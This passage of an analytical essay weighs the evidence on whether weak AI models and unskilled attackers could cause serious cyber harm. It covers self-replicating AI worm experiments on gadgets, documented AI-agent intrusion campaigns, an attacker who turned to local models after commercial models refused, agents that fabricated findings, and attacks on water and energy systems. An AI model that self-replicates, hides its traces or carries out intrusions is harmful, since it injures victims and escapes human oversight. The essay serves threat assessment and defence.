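Guan and colleagues deliberately did not teach their worm to hide. They warn that an attacker could have the model delete logs or imitate normal traffic. A small model might do this badly, since it often made mistakes on simpler tasks, but neither experiment provides evidence about how well it would do.

Security professionals took the Toronto result seriously without treating it as an emergency. Trevor Horwitz, chief information security officer at TrustNet, told TechTarget that real networks are messy, and that their security tools, old systems and inconsistent settings make it harder for a worm to spread. He expects attackers to use AI for individual parts of an attack first. Mike Wilkes, who holds the same post at Aikido Security, thinks an attacker is already working on such a worm, but he offered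 no evidence. Mogensen (2026) reports in *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* that David Lie, who had given the researchers feedback on their manuscript, called the work a "wake-up call". The paper had not passed peer review when Page (2026) described it in late June in *'You can't patch your way out of it'*.

Horwitz's objection is reasonable, but messiness can also help an adaptive worm. Old systems and inconsistent settings often create weaknesses, and they hinder a fixed program more than they hinder a model that can adjust its plan. The security tools are a stronger reason to doubt that the laboratory results would carry over, though large companies are more likely to have them than a forty-person firm is.

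### Could the worm live in household gadgets?

In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) suggest that small models may be only months away from spreading through devices such as televisions, cameras and ovens. These devices lack data-centre GPUs, but they are numerous and their owners rarely check them for malware. Zhou and Freeman, who work for Anthropic, base their estimate on three separate experiments.

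The first tested whether the hardware was powerful enough. The researchers bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes for about $55 each and divided a model with roughly 25 billion parameters among them. The model ran, but it produced only 0.39 tokens per second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. If attacking one machine takes 300 answers of 500 tokens each, in line with the "hundreds" of answers per target in Toronto, the boxes would need about four and a half days just to generate those answers.

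In the second experiment, a model with 9 billion parameters had to get a language model running on unfamiliar hardware. It succeeded on eight of nine types, which ranged from small developer boards to Mac computers. This is an advantage over Mirai and similar programs, whose creators had to prepare a version for each type of device.

The third experiment tested the full cycle of finding a device, copying files to it, starting a model there and moving on to the next. The researchers simulated eight Android devices and left them without password protection, so the worm did not have to break in. GLM-5.2 reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the other. No other open-weight model completed the cycle by itself.

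GLM-5.2, the only model that completed the cycle, has 744 billion parameters and takes up more than a terabyte, which is too large for the simulated devices. It ran on a separate server throughout the test and installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the devices instead of copying itself. The models that could fit on the devices failed to complete the cycle, so TechRadar's claim that smaller models are "already capable" of self-replication is wrong for these devices.

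This seems to conflict with the Palisade experiment, in which a model with 27 billion parameters replicated itself. But Palisade's model had to succeed only once to count, on a server with a powerful GPU, and it still failed two thirds of the time. Zhou and Freeman likewise found that models of up to 30 billion parameters can do many of the individual steps but make mistakes when combining them.

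Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 on their test by the end of 2026 if progress continues at the historical rate. This is plausible, given how much the newer models improved in Palisade's experiment. A working gadget worm might still not exist by then, because the test left out the break-in and the model would have to run on very slow hardware. Better notes might help. In one of Anthropic's tests, each generation of copies inherited advice from the previous one, and the success rate rose from 45% to as much as 84%, according to Scripps News' *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns*.

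A worm's slowness may matter less on gadgets than on office computers. Zhou and Freeman expect the number of infected devices to take days to double. That would give defenders of a monitored company network plenty of time, but the owner of a hijacked TV box may leave it infected for months. Under the formula for the spread threshold, a copy that makes only one attempt a week can still keep an outbreak going if nobody removes it. Schneier told Scripps News that many such devices cannot be patched, so the only fix is to throw them away and buy new ones.

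Internet providers can sometimes get infections removed instead, by isolating customers whose devices are infected. *Anthropic предупреждает* (2026), a Russian news report on the research, gives the example of Mirai, where 92% of infections were removed within 14 days. That figure can't describe the whole botnet, which still had about a sixth of its peak number of devices three months later. It may refer to the customers of a provider that isolated infected users.

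Anthropic based its scenario for a large gadget worm on Kimwolf, a botnet that infected more than two million devices, mostly off-brand TV boxes. According to *Anthropic предупреждает*, such a swarm would have only about as much computing power as 40 specialised AI chips. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic warns of AI ‘worms’ spreading across smart gadgets* (2026) reports that Zhou and Freeman called their estimate rough because it relied on one type of gadget and one past botnet. If it is even approximately right, hijacking millions of gadgets would give a weak AI very little extra computing power. The devices would be much more useful for flooding websites with traffic, as Mirai's were, and Kimwolf reached its size without a language model choosing its targets.

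## What have unskilled attackers done with AI so far?

Criminals have been using AI agents to break into organisations since at least the summer of 2025. Most of the attackers in the best-documented cases used capable commercial models instead of running small ones themselves. Their attacks are therefore better evidence of what unskilled people can do with capable AI than of what less capable AI can do.

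### Attackers who relied on AI

In August 2025 Anthropic (2025) described a criminal who had used Claude Code, its coding agent, to steal data and threaten to publish it unless the victims paid. The attacker hit at least 17 organisations, including health care providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The Japan Times (2025) reported demands of $75,000 to $500,000 in cryptocurrency. The attacker did not encrypt the victims' files, and backups could not stop the stolen data from being published.

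The attacker used Claude Code at nearly every stage of the operation. Help Net Security's *Agentic AI coding assistant helped attacker breach, extort 17 distinct organizations* (2025) reports that it searched for vulnerable systems, collected passwords, helped the attacker move through networks and wrote malware. It also analyzed stolen financial records to estimate how much each victim could pay. But the attacker gave it detailed instructions on methods and which targets to prioritize, which suggests some knowledge of hacking. Anthropic also called the operation sophisticated. The published sums are demands, so they do not show how much the attacker earned.

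The next attacker, a Russian speaker with clearer limits, got into more than 600 FortiGate devices in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026, according to *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) from AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business. FortiGate devices are firewalls, and many also let employees log in to a company's network from outside. The attacker looked for devices with control pages open to the internet and tried common passwords. None of the breached devices used multifactor authentication. This stage did not require a software flaw, and Mirai had used much the same method on cameras ten years earlier without any AI.

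AI made more of a difference once the attacker was inside. The firewalls held passwords and maps of the networks behind them, and the attacker used at least two commercial AI services to write programs that sorted this information and to plan the next steps. The attacker copied the entire database of user credentials at several organisations. The attacker also targeted backup servers, as criminals often do before installing ransomware, but AWS did not report any ransomware.

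The same attacker failed at almost everything harder. The AI services produced technically accurate commands, but the attacker could not adapt when a network differed from the plan, or work out why an exploit had failed. In their notes, the attacker repeatedly recorded that targets had patched software or closed connections, and described one victim's most important systems as "well-protected". AWS found that the attacker usually moved on from such networks to easier ones.

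The campaign had fewer than 600 victims, because some organisations owned several of the 600 devices. Nobody knows how many devices the attacker tried, so its success rate is unknown.

The most detailed record of a novice comes from OALABS, a group of malware researchers. In early 2026, an attacker took over a server belonging to a friend of the group and ran Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex on it. The owner copied the attacker's files before cleaning up the machine. OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, published that June, draws on more than 1,000 sessions from those files, which include the attacker's requests and the models' reasoning. The sessions document break-ins at 14 or more companies.

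Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) describes an attacker who often gave the agent only a vague request and left it to find exposed services, look for flaws, write the exploit and collect the data. He got Claude Code in February by copying a software developer's server where it was already installed and logged in. The models' safeguards mostly failed, and Claude Code and Codex together recorded only ten policy violations.

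Most of those ten came when the attacker asked how to turn the stolen data into money. He eventually got suggestions, and Claude ranked the victims by how much they might pay. However, Help Net Security reports that nothing in the logs confirms that he made any money. This fits Herley's argument that making money from a break-in is harder than breaking in, although a payment could have reached the attacker without leaving a trace on that server. He was also bad at hiding, and the logs revealed his identity and location, according to TechRadar's *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex*.

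### What does a break-in cost?

In October 2026 Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, found attackers using about two dozen copies of Cairn, a free harness that lets AI agents work on a problem for hours. Cairn's author says it was not meant for hacking. The attackers had left their copies open to the internet, so Fagerland could watch them at work.

The busiest of them, a Chinese speaker, had started on 25 September with online shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. Within about three weeks the agents had tried more than 1,200 websites and broken into more than 100, according to Reuters' *How A Chinese-Speaking Hacker Used AI Agents To Breach Over 100 Companies*. The attacker's instructions ran to fewer than 100 Chinese characters. Fagerland put the cost of the computing at roughly $5,000, an estimate that does not come from an actual bill. Taking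 the round numbers:

*success rate = 100 / 1,200 ≈ 8%*

*cost per website tried = $5,000 / 1,200 ≈ $4*

*cost per break-in = $5,000 / 100 = $50*

These figures are the first real values for part of the earlier formula for expected loss. The weak AI in the invented example cost 50 cents per target and got into 0.6% of them, or about $83 per break-in. Fagerland's attacker paid about eight times as much per target but succeeded fourteen times as often. The 8% combines the share of sites with a usable weakness and the agents' success rate on those sites, and the data don't separate the two. It may also be too high for websites in general, if the attacker picked shops that looked easy.

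The break-ins cost $50 each, which would be far too much to pay for ordinary hijacked computers. By Herley's figures, those once sold for less than 20 cents apiece. An online shop that handles card payments could be worth far more. The attacker apparently wanted lasting access to shopping and payment systems, according to TechRadar's *Chinese hacker hits over 100 company websites using AI agents*.

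The agents also kept working on individual sites for many hours. Reuters reports that a successful break-in typically took 23 hours, while TechRadar gives 23 hours as the average for all the sites, including those the agents abandoned. If TechRadar is right, the campaign took about 27,600 hours of work, or nearly 14 years for one person working full time. To fit that into three weeks, the agents must have worked on about 55 sites at once, day and night. If only the successful attacks took that long, the total would be much smaller, but still more than one person could do in three weeks.

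Some of the work was difficult. At one large company, the agents found no weakness in the main application, so they searched for related systems, came across a control panel and spent hours working out how to exploit a subtle flaw in it. A program with fixed instructions could not have done this. "It's not script kiddie stuff," Fagerland told Reuters. But he singled out that case because it impressed him, and most of the hundred may have been much simpler.

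It is unclear how unskilled this attacker was. The short instructions could have come from a beginner with nothing to add or an expert who knew what to leave out, but they did specify preferred kinds of attack.

### Were the AIs weak?

The novice in the OALABS case used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex, which OALABS describes as at least one generation behind the frontier. A generation lasts only a few months, so these were still strong models. The researchers thought less restrictive models such as Kimi could probably do the same, but they did not test this.

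In August 2026, the Israeli company Gambit Security described a clearer case of attackers using an older model. A group of Russian-speaking extortionists had broken into seven organisations, and their agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was well behind Anthropic's best model by then. Reuters (2026) could not establish how much the agent had contributed to the break-ins.

As with Sonnet 4.5, attackers have not needed the strongest models to do damage. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers attacks that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The attackers used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its stronger Fable and Mythos models. The company credits its safeguards, although it had also kept Mythos Preview from the general public. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026)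 describes a study of logs that hackers of all skill levels had accidentally exposed. Those hackers did, however, mostly prefer commercial models.

The best evidence on open-weight models comes from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. In August and September 2026, Chinese-speaking attackers used Cairn for 25 operations against at least 19 organisations, and broke into or took data from ten. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (2026), 13 operations ran on GLM 5.2 and 12 on two versions of DeepSeek V4. Eight of those 12 used V4 Flash, the cheap model that missed most of the flaws in Semgrep's test. The attackers seem to have switched to the larger V4 Pro when Flash failed against a target, which suggests that the stronger model still helped.

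The attackers used familiar flaws, such as default passwords and old vulnerabilities. Unit 42 concluded that AI had increased the number of attacks but not their complexity. The models were weaker than frontier models, but GLM 5.2 is far too large to run on a single GPU, and the attackers were probably not beginners. Unit 42 suspects that they were gathering intelligence for China. Before one operation, someone had collected shared passwords for the target's network and given them to the agent.

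AI was less successful in an earlier case, which Unit 42 reported in July. Another Chinese-speaking attacker let a DeepSeek model find and attack targets without supervision. Both of the model's independent attacks failed because the targets required a login, according to UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own*, and the only confirmed break-ins were those the attacker carried out by hand. Unit 42 called the margin of failure narrow because systems with weaker default settings would have let the model in. That is true, but many failed attacks would have worked on a less secure target.

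The attacker who came closest to relying on local models was a Taiwanese operator whom the security company Acronis described in November 2026. He used commercial models to build a system of 12 agents, which Acronis calls BOSSAI, but the models repeatedly refused to carry out attacks. Cybernews' *Single hacker uses 12 AI agents to launch global cyberattacks* reports that he turned to weaker local models on rented GPUs. The refusals made his work harder, but he still targeted hundreds of organisations in 11 countries and stole medical and personal data from some of them. He was not a novice, however, and the researchers compared his system to those that many professionals try to build. He had to coordinate all 12 agents himself because they did not communicate with one another.

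| Campaign | The attacker's skill | The AI | Reported break-ins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion, 2025 | Unclear | Claude Code | At least 17 organisations |
| FortiGate, early 2026 | Low to medium | At least two commercial services | Over 600 devices |
| OALABS logs, early 2026 | Low | Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex | At least 14 companies |
| NorForge, autumn 2026 | Unclear | Probably DeepSeek, perhaps with Claude | Over 100 websites |
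| Unit 42, August and September 2026 | Probably experienced | GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 | 10 organisations |
| BOSSAI, 2026 | High | Local models for the attacks | Several, total unclear |

None of these cases clearly combines an unskilled person with a weak AI, though the NorForge case might. According to TechRadar, Fagerland thought the attacker was probably using Claude Code with a DeepSeek model, but he found it very hard to tell. If he was right, Anthropic's product was only the harness, and the open-weight DeepSeek model did the hacking.

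There is even less evidence of attackers using models that malware could carry with it. In 2025 the antivirus company ESET found ransomware that used gpt-oss-20b, one of the small models in AISLE's tests. ESET thought the ransomware was a proof of concept and, according to Help Net Security, saw no sign of an active threat.

Attackers can now download several harnesses made for security testing, so not having one is no longer much of an obstacle for a beginner. The FBI warned on 13 November that attackers had been using one of them, ARTEX, since at least August against hospitals, banks, energy companies and government bodies. These harnesses can find and exploit simple vulnerabilities and change tactics when something fails. But they leave a lot of traces, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026), so a victim who monitors the network has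 a good chance of noticing the attack.

Google's researchers also found a more worrying system on a server that its Russian-speaking operator had left exposed. The system analyzed new patches for popular web software, identified the flaw each one repaired, then wrote and launched an exploit with no human involved. Such a system would spare a weak attacker the usual wait for a published exploit. But it used both frontier and local models, and the report does not separate their contributions, so the case is poor evidence that a small model could do this alone.

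### How much harm did they do?

A break-in can be almost harmless. Three well-known companies on the list of NorForge's victims answered questions from Reuters. Deere, which makes farm equipment, had no indication that the attacker had reached sensitive information. SharkNinja, which makes home appliances, said the affected website held only product support information. The engine maker Cummins was investigating a possible attack on a site run by one of its suppliers. Reuters could not determine how much data, if any, the attacker had taken from the hundred or so victims.

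Other campaigns clearly did more damage. In September, Gambit reported that an attacker with AI agents had breached 25 companies and stolen at least 600,000 credit card records. In the Unit 42 case, Cairn's logs recorded access to more than a million member records at an American teachers' union. The attackers also overwrote a live ballot document at an industry standards organisation. The BOSSAI operator took case records from Taipei's emergency dispatch system and about 206,800 residential phone records in Mexico.

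The loss from stolen records is hard to estimate because it depends on what was taken. A bank can cancel a stolen card before anyone uses it, but a medical history stays exposed. Most of these attacks fall at the lowest level of the scale of harm, a loss to one firm, repeated across many firms. Nothing in the reports suggests that any of them stopped a whole sector from working.

The widest harm came from more experienced criminals. Anthropic reports that suspected members of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, broke into a business software supplier and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. AI agents did nearly all of the work. A novice who happened to break into the same supplier might be able to do similar damage, because the number of victims depended on how many customers' data the supplier held.

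Some victims do know exactly how much an attack cost them. In several cases in 2026, attackers broke into companies' cloud accounts and used them to run AI models at the owner's expense. Mandiant found fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, and in the worst cases $1 million before anyone stopped the abuse. Help Net Security reports that criminals then resell the stolen access. NorForge's attacker paid $50 per break-in, but criminals using stolen access could pay almost nothing because another victim would be charged for the AI.

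AI can also do harm by producing exploits that don't work. After patches for two flaws in the PHP programming language came out on 21 October, hundreds of useless exploits appeared online, and security specialists had to check each one. A model that can't write a working exploit can therefore still waste time that specialists could spend repairing other systems.

### How far can the reports be trusted?

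Investigators discovered the FortiGate attacker, the OALABS novice, BOSSAI, the patch-reading system and the NorForge attackers through files or control pages left where other people could get at them. Attackers who secure their servers properly are much less likely to end up in a report, so the known cases are biased towards careless people and may make AI-assisted crime look more like the work of beginners than it is. Anthropic's cases are biased differently, because it only sees people who use its own models and it chose its most notable and novel cases instead of typical ones.

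Failed campaigns are also missing from the record, because someone who asks an agent to break into 50 companies and fails every time leaves no victim to call an investigator. The NorForge and Unit 42 cases are unusually valuable because they include the number of targets attackers tried. Their success rates, 8% and 53%, still come from campaigns that did well enough to attract attention.

Records written by an AI agent need checking as well, because models sometimes report successes that never happened. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that suspected Chinese state hackers had used Claude against about 30 organisations, and that Claude had done 80% to 90% of the work. Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* says Claude also invented findings and reported passwords that did not work. In the NorForge case, only Deere, SharkNinja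 and two smaller businesses confirmed a break-in to Reuters. The rest of the hundred could be real, but most of the public evidence for them comes from the agents' own records.

Security companies sell protection against these attacks, so they gain when people are alarmed. An AI developer's motives are more mixed, because reporting that its product helped criminals is embarrassing but also advertises how capable the product is. Dan Tentler, who co-founded the security company Phobos Group, responded to Anthropic's November claim by asking for logs. He wondered why the models would cooperate so well with attackers when they frustrated everyone else. Bob Rudis of the security company GreyNoise thought AI had sped up the work of a tiny fraction of attackers without meaningfully changing the threat, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage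 campaign*.

Later evidence answers part of this criticism. OALABS had full logs of the kind Tentler wanted to see in the earlier case, and they show agents doing most of the technical work for someone who contributed little. Reuters independently reviewed the NorForge attacker's activity and identified the victims. This is strong evidence that agents can carry out simple intrusions with very little supervision. Rudis's other point has held up better, because the attackers still rely mostly on weak passwords and unpatched systems.

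Nobody has measured how much these attackers would have achieved without AI. AWS believes that the FortiGate campaign would once have needed a larger and more skilled team. That seems right for the programs the attacker wrote and the work inside the networks, but ordinary scanning software could have found the firewalls and guessed their passwords. The OALABS novice probably depended on AI much more, since he left even the choice of exploit to the agent. A proper estimate would compare attackers who use AI with similar attackers who don't, which is difficult because criminals rarely agree to take part in studies.

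## Could such attacks disable essential services or cost lives?

Most AI-assisted attacks recorded so far caused losses to single firms. Human attackers have caused more serious harm, closing a fuel pipeline, stopping a turbine at a power plant and contributing to a patient's death. In several cases they got in with a stolen or default password. A weak AI might manage that step but fail at the rest of the attack.

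### Stopping a service from the office network

In May 2021 criminals broke into the computer network of Colonial Pipeline, which carries about 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company's chief executive, Joseph Blount, told a Senate committee that they logged in through an old remote-access account that had a password but no multifactor authentication. Their ransomware encrypted office computers, and there is no public evidence that it reached the equipment that moves the fuel. The company shut the pipeline down because it feared the attack would spread, and restarted it five days later. Filling stations in several states ran out of fuel, partly because drivers rushed to fill their tanks.

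Change Healthcare, which processes insurance claims and payments for much of the American health system, had a similar weakness. Andrew Witty, who ran Change Healthcare's parent company, told Congress that in February 2024 criminals used a stolen password to log in through a remote-access page that lacked multifactor authentication. The attack left pharmacies unable to check patients' insurance, and many hospitals went unpaid for weeks. Although the attackers did not have to break into any hospitals, 74% of those surveyed by the American Hospital Association reported a direct effect on patient care, such as delays in getting insurers to approve treatment.

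The attack on Synnovis in June 2024 did more direct medical harm. Synnovis runs blood tests for hospitals in south-east London, and ransomware disabled most of its systems. According to NHS England, the two worst-affected hospital trusts postponed more than 10,000 outpatient appointments and about 1,700 planned procedures. A year later, King's College Hospital confirmed that a patient had died unexpectedly during the disruption. Its investigation found several contributing factors, including a long wait for a blood test result because of the attack. Much less is publicly known about how the criminals got in, so this case is better evidence of the harm an attack can do than of the skill it requires.

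None of these attackers needed to understand how a pump or a blood analyser works. The harm was large because many other organisations depended on one company, as when WannaCry disrupted hospitals it had not infected. This is the most plausible way for a weak AI to cause harm beyond a single firm. However, the attackers at Change Healthcare spent nine days moving through the network and copying data before they released the ransomware, and small models are bad at such long sequences of steps. An AI attacking thousands of random targets would also have to hit, by chance, one of the few companies that so many others rely on.

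### Taking over the controllers

Small, rugged computers called programmable logic controllers (PLCs) usually control the pumps, valves and motors at a water works or power station. PLCs and the other computers that run machinery are known as operational technology (OT). An attacker who controls OT can directly affect the physical world.

In November 2023 hackers took over a controller at a pumping station belonging to the water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. The US government linked them to Iran's Revolutionary Guard. CISA blamed poor password security and the controller's exposure to the internet. The station regulated water pressure for two nearby townships. Staff switched it to manual operation, and the drinking water remained safe. US agencies later counted at least 75 such devices compromised in the same campaign, including 34 in the American water sector.

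A larger series of attacks on American water utilities began in July 2026. Attackers locked operators out of controllers that were open to the internet by changing the controllers' passwords and network addresses. CISA counted more than 100 targeted systems that month, according to TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026*. In Minnesota, a coordinated attack on more than 30 municipal systems forced one treatment plant offline for a few hours, according to Mondaq's *Rising Cyberattacks On U.S. Water Infrastructure*. Utilities in at least seven states reported incidents to the FBI.

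Some of the effects were potentially dangerous, even though the outages lasted only a few hours. The FBI reported flooding and a loss of water pressure, and low pressure can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes. Some utilities told customers to boil their water. Mondaq reports that in related activity, attackers disabled the controllers' shutdown and alarm functions without the operators' knowledge. These reports don't prove that anyone became ill, but disabling alarms removes one of the protections that normally keep an outage from becoming an accident.

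The attack on Polish energy sites on 29 December 2025 is the best-documented example of the difference between gaining access to a system and causing physical effects. According to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's national incident-response team, the attackers got into at least 30 wind and solar farms. Every farm had a remote-login page that did not require multifactor authentication, and many devices behind it still had their default passwords. The attackers used these passwords to disable the controllers, often by overwriting their built-in software.

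The grid operators lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely, but the farms kept generating electricity. CERT Polska believes the attackers had enough access to interrupt generation as well. Even so, losing all 30 farms would not have destabilised the national grid at the time. On some operators' computers, the default password had been changed, and the attackers did no damage there because they failed to break the new one.

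On the same day, the attackers tried to erase the computers of a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers, but security software blocked the attempt. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* describes a more successful attack on a smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people. The attackers reached this plant from a wind farm, through a private mobile network that connected energy sites to a grid operator, and found a controller that still had its default password.

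After exploring the smaller plant's network for a week, the attackers stopped several controllers and locked the staff out of them. A steam turbine and a water treatment system shut down. The staff began resetting the controllers and reloading their programs from backups while the attackers were still in the network. The outage was short, and no customer lost heat or electricity. The plant at first blamed a contractor doing maintenance there, so similar attacks elsewhere may have gone unrecognised.

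Default passwords made the attacks in Poland much easier, but the attackers also had some skill. They coordinated attacks on dozens of sites and found a way into the smaller plant that CERT Polska had never seen used in a real attack. The main physical effect was that one turbine was briefly out of action.

Some attacks in 2026 had worse physical effects. A British gas-turbine plant was offline for four days, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026). In France, hackers manipulated supermarket refrigeration systems to spoil food and start fires, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*. Refrigeration systems are much simpler than power stations and probably have fewer safeguards, so they may be a more realistic target for a weak attacker seeking to cause physical damage.

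### Why is lasting damage harder than getting in?

Office computers are much alike, so an attack that works on one often works on thousands. Industrial equipment varies far more, and even two controllers from the same manufacturer can need different exploits. Researchers at the security company Forescout used Claude to adapt an exploit from one controller to another, according to ITPro's *Security researchers warn of AI-powered PLC attacks in wake of Siemens advisories*. This took about eight and a half hours and $536 in model fees, but experts had to steer the model away from dead ends. Forescout concluded that "substantial barriers remain".

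An attacker also needs to know what each setting in the particular plant does and how the machines affect one another, as its engineers do. A number stored in a controller might set the speed of a fan or the dose of a chemical, and changing it at random is more likely to trigger an alarm than a disaster. The intruders at the smaller Polish plant had a week to learn this but still failed to connect to some of the motor drives because they looked for the control page in the wrong place.

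Safety systems add another obstacle. Many plants have relief valves or separate controllers that shut a machine down when its pressure or speed gets too high. An attacker who sets these off causes an outage, but the shutdown is designed to keep the machine from breaking. To cause lasting damage, the attacker usually has to defeat both the safety system and the ordinary controls without the staff noticing. Staff can often run the equipment by hand while the automatic controls are out of action, as they did at Aliquippa.

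Stuxnet, a worm discovered in 2010, got past all these obstacles. Its creators wanted to destroy centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. The plant's control network was not connected to the internet, so the worm could spread on USB sticks, and it used four zero-days. When it found the right Siemens controllers, it changed the speed of the centrifuges while showing the operators recordings of normal readings. The Institute for Science and International Security estimated that it may have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has officially admitted responsibility.

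Stuxnet infected roughly 100,000 computers, but nearly all of those infections caused no physical damage because the worm attacked only controllers set up like those at the Natanz plant. Its creators needed detailed knowledge of the plant and probably tested the worm on real centrifuges. A weak AI might be able to infect many computers, but there is no evidence that it could do the engineering required for an attack like Stuxnet.

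Switching a machine off takes much less knowledge than destroying it. The attackers in Poland also targeted Siemens controllers but only had to stop them. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) points out that industrial systems can react badly to unexpected traffic, so a clumsy attacker might even cause an outage by accident. A weak AI that repeatedly tried the wrong commands could therefore disrupt a plant without understanding it. Keeping staff from restarting the plant would be much harder.

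### Has AI helped anyone reach industrial equipment?

The clearest case is an attack on the water utility that serves the Monterrey area in Mexico. In January 2026 an unknown hacker broke into its office network as part of a campaign against several Mexican government organisations. *AI in the Breach*, an analysis by the industrial security company Dragos, draws on more than 350 files from the campaign, mostly malicious programs written by AI. The hacker used Claude for most of the technical work and OpenAI's models to process the stolen data.

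The hacker had shown no interest in industrial equipment and no real knowledge of it. While mapping the office network, Claude found a server that connected it to the utility's industrial systems, and identified the server as a valuable target without being told. Claude studied the manufacturer's documentation, compiled a list of likely passwords and tried them automatically. None worked, and Dragos found no evidence that the hacker reached the industrial systems.

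Claude supplied some of the specialist knowledge that the hacker lacked, which weakens one of the usual barriers to attacks on infrastructure. But recognising a gateway takes much less knowledge than damaging a water system, and Claude got no further because it could not guess a password. Claude is also a capable commercial model, and a small model might not have recognised the gateway.

Other attackers have been using AI to write programs that can read and change the memory of Siemens controllers. *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), a joint warning from the US agencies NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, describes attackers who look for badly protected controllers on the internet and disguise their programs as ordinary monitoring tools. The agencies think the attackers are probably exploring targets and preparing for later disruption. The agencies list equipment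 damage and safety incidents as possible results but do not report any, and they do not name the AI models involved.

As of October 2026, nobody had publicly attributed the year's disruptions at water utilities or the British power plant to AI, according to Help Net Security. The attackers may still have used AI without leaving a trace. But simple methods had worked in 2023, so AI is not needed to explain why these attacks succeeded.

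Laboratory tests suggest that success in planning an attack depends heavily on the model used. Frenos, a security company, gave ten models information about industrial targets and asked them to plan attacks. Sabin reports that three models produced a successful plan in roughly 90% of attempts. The best American open-weight model succeeded in only 5.2%, and the best foreign one in 36.2%. Even three others that Frenos considered frontier models scored only between 17.9% and 31.9%.

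Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders cannot check whether some scored badly because they refused to help. It used a simple harness, and a better one might have raised the scores. But Yeni Şafak reports that the models sometimes left out essential steps or assumed access they did not have. The models also planned their attacks from information Frenos had supplied, so even the 90% score does not mean that they could find and disable real water systems.

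The consultancy Booz Allen let frontier models act on real equipment in a laboratory built to resemble a factory. Help Net Security reports that the models achieved all eight of the test objectives, and that one got from the edge of the network to the industrial controls in just over 16 minutes. In the final test, a model took control of a robotic arm and moved it after a person approved the action. The models mostly relied on default passwords and the equipment's own commands.

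Booz Allen's result is a good reason to doubt that specialised equipment will stop a frontier model for long. It is much weaker evidence about small models, which often fail to connect one step to the next. Moving a robotic arm is also far less serious than causing lasting damage. Real plants have more safeguards, and their staff would try to stop the attack.

### Could many outages add up to a catastrophe?

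In 2023 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt described four ways a future AI might cause a catastrophe. In one, a government uses an AI to attack a chosen target and trains it to make smaller copies of itself that can run on whatever computers it takes over. Some copies lose the restriction to that target and infect a large share of the world's computers and phones. People cannot rebuild because the AI keeps finding new ways into repaired devices.

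Steinhardt thought this was one of his more plausible scenarios, and gave each scenario a 3% to 20% chance of something like it being possible. But when he looked into the details, the hacking and bioweapons scenarios seemed harder to carry out than he had expected, which moderately lowered his estimate of the chance of catastrophe. For example, engineers told him that running a large AI across hijacked consumer devices might be about 1,000 times less efficient than using specialised hardware. A security researcher he consulted was very uncertain how large such an outbreak could become.

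The smaller copies resemble the "narrow AI viruses" that Turchin and Denkenberger imagined. However, Steinhardt's story depends on the AI having superhuman hacking skills. A weak AI that used known flaws and default passwords would run out of ways in as owners secured their devices. It might cause a large outbreak, but it could not easily make the damage permanent.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues that AI could cause a catastrophe without any single system being overwhelmingly capable. Under her "accumulative" hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken societies until a further shock causes a collapse from which they cannot recover. In her example, set in 2035, AI has already made financial markets unstable and damaged public trust through fake media and mass surveillance. A cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents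 at once. The blackouts lead to economic collapse, unrest and eventually wars, while governments are too divided to cooperate.

Many weak AIs could contribute to the gradual decline in Kasirzadeh's story, for example through constant theft and disruption. But a coordinated attack on three continents' power grids finally triggers the collapse, and the attacks in Poland and America achieved nothing close to that. A natural disaster or a war might also trigger such a collapse, in which case a weak AI could help cause a catastrophe that it couldn't cause alone.

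Kasirzadeh considers the objection that humanity has recovered from the collapse of past civilisations. She replies that the modern world is much more closely connected, and gives the example of COVID-19, which disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption can spread quickly around the world, but most of those systems recovered, so it is poor evidence that the result would be irreversible. Kasirzadeh sees no inherent reason to think the accumulative hypothesis less likely than a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, but acknowledges that it needs further support, including from computer simulations.

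For many local outages to become something much worse, they would have to overlap. If outages happen at a steady rate, the number at any one time is:

*sites out of action = new outages per day × average days to recover*

The United States has about 50,000 community water systems. An attacker who wanted to keep a tenth of them, or 5,000, out of service would have to disable 20,000 systems a day if each recovered in six hours, but only about 167 a day if each took 30 days. CISA counted just over 100 targeted systems in all of July 2026, and most of those probably kept supplying water.

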